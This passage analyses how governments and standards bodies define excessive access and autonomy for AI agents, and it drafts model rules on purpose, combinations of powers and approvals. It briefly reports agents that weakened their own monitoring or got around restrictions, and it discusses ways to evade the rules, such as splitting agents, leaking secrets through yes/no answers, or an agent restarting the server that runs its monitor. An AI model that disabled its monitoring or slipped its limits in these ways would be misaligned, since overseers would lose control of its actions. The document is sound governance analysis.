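Companies have filled this gap with their own limits. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on their permissions, data, human oversight and other factors. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those in the middle go through an impact assessment. The higher levels require an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. An auditor could check whether MSD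 follows this scheme, but another company could set different limits and comply with the framework equally well.

The bank OCBC limits autonomy more directly. Its agents draft memos on where private-banking customers' wealth came from, but they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make the decisions. It is fairly easy to check whether an agent can start work by itself, but OWASP's definition of excessive autonomy doesn't cover it.

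### A test that doesn't depend on need

IMDA's advice on delegation comes closer to a measurable test. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. If *P* is the set of actions that other systems permit the agent to take, and *H* is the set permitted to the person who authorised it, the rule is

*P* ⊆ *H*

An inspector can compare the two sets of records without deciding what the job needs. The calendar bot in the Five Eyes guidance fails if the employee who uses it can't see everyone's meetings. The email assistant still passes, because its user may send mail to anyone. The rule also barely restricts an agent that works for a system administrator.

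The rule requires systems that can distinguish the agent from the person. IMDA says current authorisation systems usually have fixed permissions and are designed for a single individual, whereas an agent may act for several people or start other agents. It therefore recommends that each agent have a unique identity and that records show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Otherwise an inspector would see only the user's login and could not tell which permissions the agent had.

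Some of the advice on approval is also specific. IMDA suggests a checkpoint for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Software can apply that limit automatically, but only to tasks with a meaningful median. IMDA suggests checkpoints for irreversible actions too, such as permanent deletions, payments and sending communications. Under that advice, an email assistant would need approval for every message, even trivial ones.

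In the framework's footnotes, IMDA credits the World Economic Forum for the distinction between action space and autonomy, the consultancy PwC for least-privilege access to tools and data, and OWASP for a catalogue of threats. It does not cite OWASP for least-privilege access, although OWASP recommends nearly the same measure.

For more detail on security, the framework refers to a draft addendum from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which covers a method called taint tracing. An engineer maps every workflow and follows how untrusted data could move through it. For the email assistant, the map would show a path from the stranger's message, through the model, to the send function. A list of permissions doesn't show that path. But somebody has to interpret the map, so two assessors could agree on the path and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

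### NIST and the US agencies

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards but doesn't regulate AI companies, does much of this work. Its 2024 profile for generative AI supplements its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury says many organisations already treat it as the main reference for governing AI.

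NIST turned to agents in more detail in 2026. Its AI standards centre, CAISI, gave companies and researchers 60 days to submit examples and recommendations on securing agents. CIO Dive reports that NIST wanted the responses to help CAISI produce technical guidelines. CAISI also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST is also publishing a series of articles on identity and authorisation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in the series, appeared in October.

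NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), also from October, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The text uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents used "AI", and refers to NIST's centre as CAISSI, apparently a new name for CAISI.

The agencies tell organisations to give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools it needs for its intended tasks. This wording is close to OWASP's "intended operation", but the agencies cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework beside it, so any borrowing from OWASP is undocumented.

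Permission limits have weaknesses, so organisations should also give agents instructions that state the scope and limits of the task. This precaution worked for Claude Code in the tests by Qu and colleagues. Organisations should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit incorrect settings and security flaws, which means organisations can't rely on permission records alone.

The text defines an incident differently from OWASP. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or security measures. A footnote counts actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. OWASP's definition covers both an email assistant that follows a stranger's injected instructions and a coding agent that wipes a database on its own initiative, but only the second could be a control incident.

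The distinction helps investigators, who need to know whether to look for an attacker or examine the model. It would be a poor basis for limiting permissions, because the same unnecessary permission can lead to either kind of harm. It can also be hard to apply after the event, since people could reasonably disagree about, for example, whether anyone had "directed" the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring. The word "significant" is also debatable, and NIST, NSA and CISA leave incident severity scores to future work.

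On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which includes a new index of attacks on agents. The public can comment until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common language. It sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it has no obvious category for an agent that takes actions it shouldn't when no one is attacking it.

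### Which parts governments have adopted

The table compares the three main texts.

| Text | What counts as too much access | Link to OWASP | Threshold | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | More than the agent's function needs | Recommends its lists | Low-risk tasks only, without a definition | Guidance |
| IMDA | More than the task needs | Cites it for threats | Each organisation sets its own | Guidance |
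| NIST, NSA and CISA | More than the intended tasks need | Least privilege refers to NIST's framework | None for access | Voluntary practices |

Governments have adopted the controls much more fully than the vocabulary. All three texts recommend least privilege, and the first two require a person to approve serious actions. But the texts use their own terms, "privilege compromise", "action-space" and "control incident", and don't keep OWASP's three causes as a set. They merge functionality and permissions into "access" and treat autonomy separately, as a matter of supervision or likelihood.

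Government guidance has adopted hardly any measurable test of excess. Each document compares an agent's access with its function or task, but none has a rule for how narrowly to describe that function or task. A general office assistant's function could therefore still be described broadly enough to justify broad access, although the Five Eyes guidance at least warns against such access. The specific controls, such as expiring credentials and a ban on agents changing their own privileges, would be easier to enforce than the principle behind them.

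### How voluntary guidance could become binding

One way to apply the definitions is through procurement. Pillsbury thinks the NIST initiative may lead to guidance that influences what buyers require, how companies check their suppliers and possibly what supervisors expect in regulated industries. A government department could then define an agent's task in the contract and refuse to buy one with more access than the task needs. That would remove much of the difficulty with OWASP's definition, because the buyer, not the company that has to meet the standard, would write it.

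Private contracts can make voluntary guidance enforceable. IMDA advises deployers to clarify each side's obligations in contracts with outside suppliers, including on security and data protection. It also suggests asking for credentials with a limited scope and logs of tool calls. If a supplier agrees to these terms, the deployer can enforce them, though a small company may have little power to negotiate with a large model provider.

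A court hearing a negligence claim might also treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful deployer would do. It would have to decide how much weight to give a text that, like the Five Eyes guidance, carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. The specific controls would probably matter most, because it is easier to show that a company never set an expiry date on a login than that the login had too much access.

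Data protection authorities can go further, because they enforce the law they interpret. A Spanish company that ignores the AEPD's guidance on agents risks a fine under the GDPR, even though the guidance isn't a statute. The guidance's limit for email assistants comes from Meta's Rule of Two, not from OWASP's definition of "excessive".

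## Drafting an autonomy rule from the security categories

A law that bans or restricts some systems has to define how much autonomy is too much, because companies need to know in advance which systems it covers. Guidance can leave that decision to each organisation. Legislators and campaigners have already tried to write such a definition, mostly by describing what a system is capable of rather than what it has permission to do.

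### How existing texts draw the line

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence, one covering systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work and the other covering systems that could both devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power. Companies would have to stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department has staff and clear rules.

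The bill separately bans "precursor" traits, and this ban matters most for agents. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The traits include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

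These traits don't seem to have thresholds. "Modify its own functions" could mean a model that retrains itself or a coding agent that edits its own settings file. OWASP's scoring system at least gives the settings-file case a lower rating.

The meaning of "automate" is just as uncertain. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such claims, distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, and automating a task from automating a whole process. On that view, AI research isn't automated while people still do the work between the tasks. Both readings are reasonable, which is a serious problem in a criminal law. The penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. Cappelletti (2026),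 in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that they include up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, but its drafting problems would affect a narrower bill too. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses that term once, without defining it.

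The sponsors' drafts also show how much a few words can change what a rule covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance, so a system exactly as good as people would have counted. The summary also covered systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A similar provision would be useful in any rule about agents, because it would cover an agent that could exceed the rule's limits after a change to one setting.

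A Senate bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would start with testing instead of a ban. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill's programme would assess systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. "Long periods" is also unclear, but an unclear term does less harm when it only determines what officials test.

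In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes rules that explicitly take autonomy into account. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He would sort systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one would face rules that depend on its use. If it were strong in two, the developer would have to register it and pass safety audits before deployment. If it were strong in all three, a government would have to approve the plan before training started. Systems above a limit on computing power would be banned until countries agreed to lift the limit.

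Aguirre counts autonomy as strong if a system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. He doesn't say how many steps are "many" or how much oversight is "significant". Because each property is either strong or not, a small disagreement about autonomy can move a capable general system from registration to prior approval.

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by setting a low bar for autonomy. Article 3 defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which a recital explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. The Act doesn't list the levels. Its definition uses autonomy to help separate AI from ordinary software, and an email summariser and an agent that runs a data centre both qualify as AI systems.

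### Why the driving levels work better

Lawmakers have successfully used one scale of autonomy, the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering association. The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply to levels 3 to 5, and the US road safety regulator uses the levels to decide which crashes companies must report.

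The levels are usable because SAE fixed three things that definitions of AI autonomy usually leave open:

- The task is driving, which SAE breaks down into steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Choosing the destination isn't part of it.
- The standard specifies who takes over when something goes wrong. At level 3, a person must be ready to drive when the car asks. At level 4, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop.
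- The manufacturer states where the system is meant to work, for example on motorways in daylight below a certain speed.

Critics of the scale object that level 3 relies on a person who has stopped paying attention to take over quickly, which people do badly. They also object that the level depends on what the manufacturer says it designed. Tesla told California that its "Full Self-Driving" feature was level 2, because the driver had to supervise it, and so stayed outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have criticised this as a loophole. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a simpler test, based on whether anyone is monitoring the vehicle in order to intervene immediately.

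A general agent lacks all three features unless somebody supplies them. Its task can be anything the user types. Often nobody is ready to take over, and stopping isn't always safe. A car can usually pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies incomplete. The agent's surroundings can include any website, and a website's owner can change it at any time.

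### Three model rules

A law could require deployers to supply what is missing. The three rules below are illustrations, and no legislature has proposed them.

- Purpose rule: The deployer must list each task the agent performs, with who can start it, which records it uses and what it produces. The agent may not have a function that none of these tasks uses.
- Combination rule: An agent, together with any memory or other agent it can exchange text with, may not be able to read private data, take in content from outsiders and send data outside, unless software separate from the model limits where the data can go. It also may not be able to change or switch off the permissions and monitoring that limit it.
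- Approval rule: An agent may not be able to take an irreversible action until a named person has seen what it will affect and approved it. An action is irreversible if the deployer could not restore the earlier state a week later.

All three rules concern what the agent is able to do, so an inspector can apply them before anything goes wrong. They apply here to four invented agents, none of which asks for approval:

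- The mail summariser only needs to read mail, but its connector and login also allow it to send.
- The coding agent fixes bugs on a programmer's laptop. It has a shell that runs under the programmer's own account and can reach the internet.
- The browser agent books travel in its user's browser, which is signed in to the user's mail and bank.
- The cloud-operations agent restarts failed servers, adds capacity and deletes unused storage for an online shop. It can't edit permissions or send data outside the company, and the company keeps backups for 30 days.

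| Agent | Purpose rule | Combination rule | Approval rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail summariser | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Coding agent with a shell | Disputed | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Browser agent | Disputed | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Cloud-operations agent | Complies | Disputed | Disputed |

The summariser is the easy case. A read-only connector and login would fix all three problems, as long as the window that shows the summary doesn't load images from the web.

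Whether the coding agent complies with the purpose rule depends on how an inspector counts functions. If the shell is one function, the agent complies because every task uses it. If each possible command is a function, the agent has thousands that no task needs. The same problem arises with the browser agent, since booking a flight and emptying a bank account both consist of clicking and typing. Its excess is that it is signed in to the bank. That is a permission, so a purpose rule limited to functions could miss it. The rule would be better if it covered the agent's whole action space.

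The cloud-operations agent complies with the purpose rule because its listed tasks use all its functions, although it could take the whole shop offline. Whether it complies with the combination rule is less clear. The agent has no permission to edit its monitoring, but the monitoring software runs on a server, and the agent's job is to restart servers. An inspector who read only the permission records would pass the agent, but one who noticed that it can switch off its monitor for a few minutes by restarting that server would fail it.

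The dispute about approval is over what "the earlier state" includes. The company can recover deleted storage from backups for 30 days, and a restarted server comes back by itself. But customers who can't place orders during the restart may go elsewhere, and backups can't restore those sales. If the earlier state includes those sales, the agent needs a person's approval to restart a server at three in the morning, when the company wants it to work alone.

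The coding agent breaks the approval rule because it can delete files that nobody has backed up and send messages that nobody can recall. Asking the programmer to approve every command would satisfy the rule, but people approve most commands without much thought. A better way to comply is to let the agent work on a copy of the project without internet access, and have a person approve the finished change before it leaves the copy. Nearly everything the agent does is then reversible, so the rule rarely requires an interruption. A rule about irreversible actions therefore gives deployers a good reason to keep backups and use test environments, which may be more useful than the approvals.

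### How the rules score

| Condition | Purpose rule | Combination rule | Approval rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observable | Yes for single-purpose tools, poorly for shells and browsers | Mostly, though some ways of sending data are hidden | Yes, if the inspector also tests the backups |
| Consistently judged | For forgotten tools, but not for broad tasks | Mostly, once the law defines "private" and "outsider" | For deletions, but less so for lost business |
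| Has a threshold | Any unused function | All three powers together, or control over its own limits | One week |
| Survives reconfiguration | No | No | Partly |
| Tracks the harm | Weakly | Well for theft, poorly for honest mistakes | Fairly well, except for copied secrets |

The approval rule handles reconfiguration best because the check can be built into the service the agent uses. If the mail server holds every outgoing message until the user approves it, the check still works when the deployer swaps one mail connector for another. It fails if the deployer connects the agent to a second mail service without a check.

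The rule's main gap is that an agent can read anything without approval, because reading leaves the earlier state intact. For example, it can copy a list of passwords into its memory. The combination rule covers the next step, in which the agent sends the passwords out.

The purpose rule is closest to OWASP's definition and scores worst. It is good at finding tools that somebody forgot to remove, which helps engineers, but it is a weak basis for deciding which systems a law should restrict.

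### How deployers could get around them

The obvious way around the combination rule is to split one agent into two, one that reads the mail and one that sends messages. The rule covers this by counting agents that exchange text as one. But nearly all the agents in an office can reach one another by email, so the rule could treat a whole company's agents as a single agent that breaks it. The rule could exempt agents that pass each other only values in a fixed format, such as a date or a "yes" or "no", as Microsoft's FIDES system does within a single agent. Enough of these values could still leak a secret, so the exemption would also need to limit their number. For example, a random password of 20 keyboard characters contains about 131 bits of information, so 132 yes-or-no answers could carry it.

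Declaring a broad purpose defeats the purpose rule more simply. Let *A* be the actions open to the agent and *N*(*d*) the actions that task *d* uses. For an agent with *k* listed tasks, the rule requires

*A* ⊆ *N*(*d*₁) ∪ *N*(*d*₂) ∪ … ∪ *N*(*d*ₖ)

Listing another task can only enlarge the set of permitted actions, so a deployer never loses by adding one. European courts don't simply accept a company's own account of its purpose when they judge necessity, but their cases take years. A stricter rule would apply the limit to each task separately, allowing the agent only the actions in *N*(*d*) while it performs task *d*. An agent whose listed tasks include "pay invoices" would then have no access to the bank while it summarises mail.

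An inspector could also check the logs for listed tasks that the agent never performs. If "answer customers" has not run in 90 days, the deployer probably listed it to justify the send function. But an agent may need some functions that it rarely uses. The cloud-operations agent might restore the shop from a backup only once in five years, but the company would need it to have that function then.

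Adding tools after an inspection is the evasion that needs the least ingenuity, and it can happen without any intent to evade. A user connects a calendar, or the maker of a connector adds a function in an update. Surprise visits help less than one might expect. If a deployer breaks the rule on one day in five, the chance that five visits on random days catch it at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A log of every change to the agent's tools and permissions would do better, if neither the agent nor the deployer could edit it. If each tool were labeled with the listed powers it supplies, software could also refuse to connect a tool that completes a forbidden combination. This check could fail because a tool's maker might get the labels wrong or not revise them after an update.

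Batch approval is the easiest way to weaken the approval rule. Suppose the cloud-operations agent wants to delete 4,000 old files that have no backup, and asks an engineer to approve "remove unused files". The request covers a single command, but it doesn't show the engineer which files would be deleted. Listing all 4,000 would satisfy the rule's wording, but reading the list would take 67 minutes at one second per file, and almost nobody would do it. EU payment rules allow a customer to approve a batch if the approval is tied to the total amount and the payees, but files have no equivalent of a total. The practical solution is again to keep a copy for a week, so that the deletion doesn't need approval.

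A deployer could also game a one-week threshold by keeping backups for exactly eight days, although a company may not notice a missing file until the end of the month. Clear thresholds usually have this problem, but a regulator could set a longer period for records that people seldom open.

### Systems classed the wrong way round

A rule based on capability and a rule based on permissions can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Under Aguirre's tiers, a simple program that automatically pays a company's invoices from an account holding €10 million is strong in autonomy at most, so it faces only rules that depend on its use. A highly capable chatbot with no tools is strong in generality and intelligence, so its developer has to register it and pass audits. A rule based on permissions would be stricter on the payment program, because a fault in it could lose the €10 million, while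 the chatbot can only produce text.

The precursor ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would do the same. It would make the chatbot's model illegal to possess if the model could hack into computers, even if nobody connected it to anything, but it would allow the payment program however much money the program controlled. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the aim is to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. The listed traits leave out what a system is connected to, which partly determines whether people can control it.

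The three model rules make the opposite mistake. They would restrict the payment program and allow the chatbot. This seems right for less capable models, but a sufficiently capable one can find its own way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Passing these rules therefore gives less assurance as models become more capable.

A combination rule might avoid both mistakes for recursive self-improvement. Narayanan argues that a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, is a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or computing thresholds. He doesn't think a person has to be involved in every task, as long as people can oversee the overall process at enough points.

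A legislator could write this as a separation of duty. No AI system, or group of systems, could hold all three of these powers unless a person decides whether to proceed from each step to the next: changing the code that trains a model, starting a large training run, and putting the new model to work on the next one. An inspector could check a company's logins and release records to see who holds these powers, without having to decide whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research. The rule would apply to a capable model because of what the company lets it do, so it would not restrict the same model when it answers questions in a chat window.

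The rule would still need to define "large" and require the person to make a real decision. An engineer who presses "start" on every run the system proposes would satisfy the wording, but in practice the system would still be deciding which runs to start.
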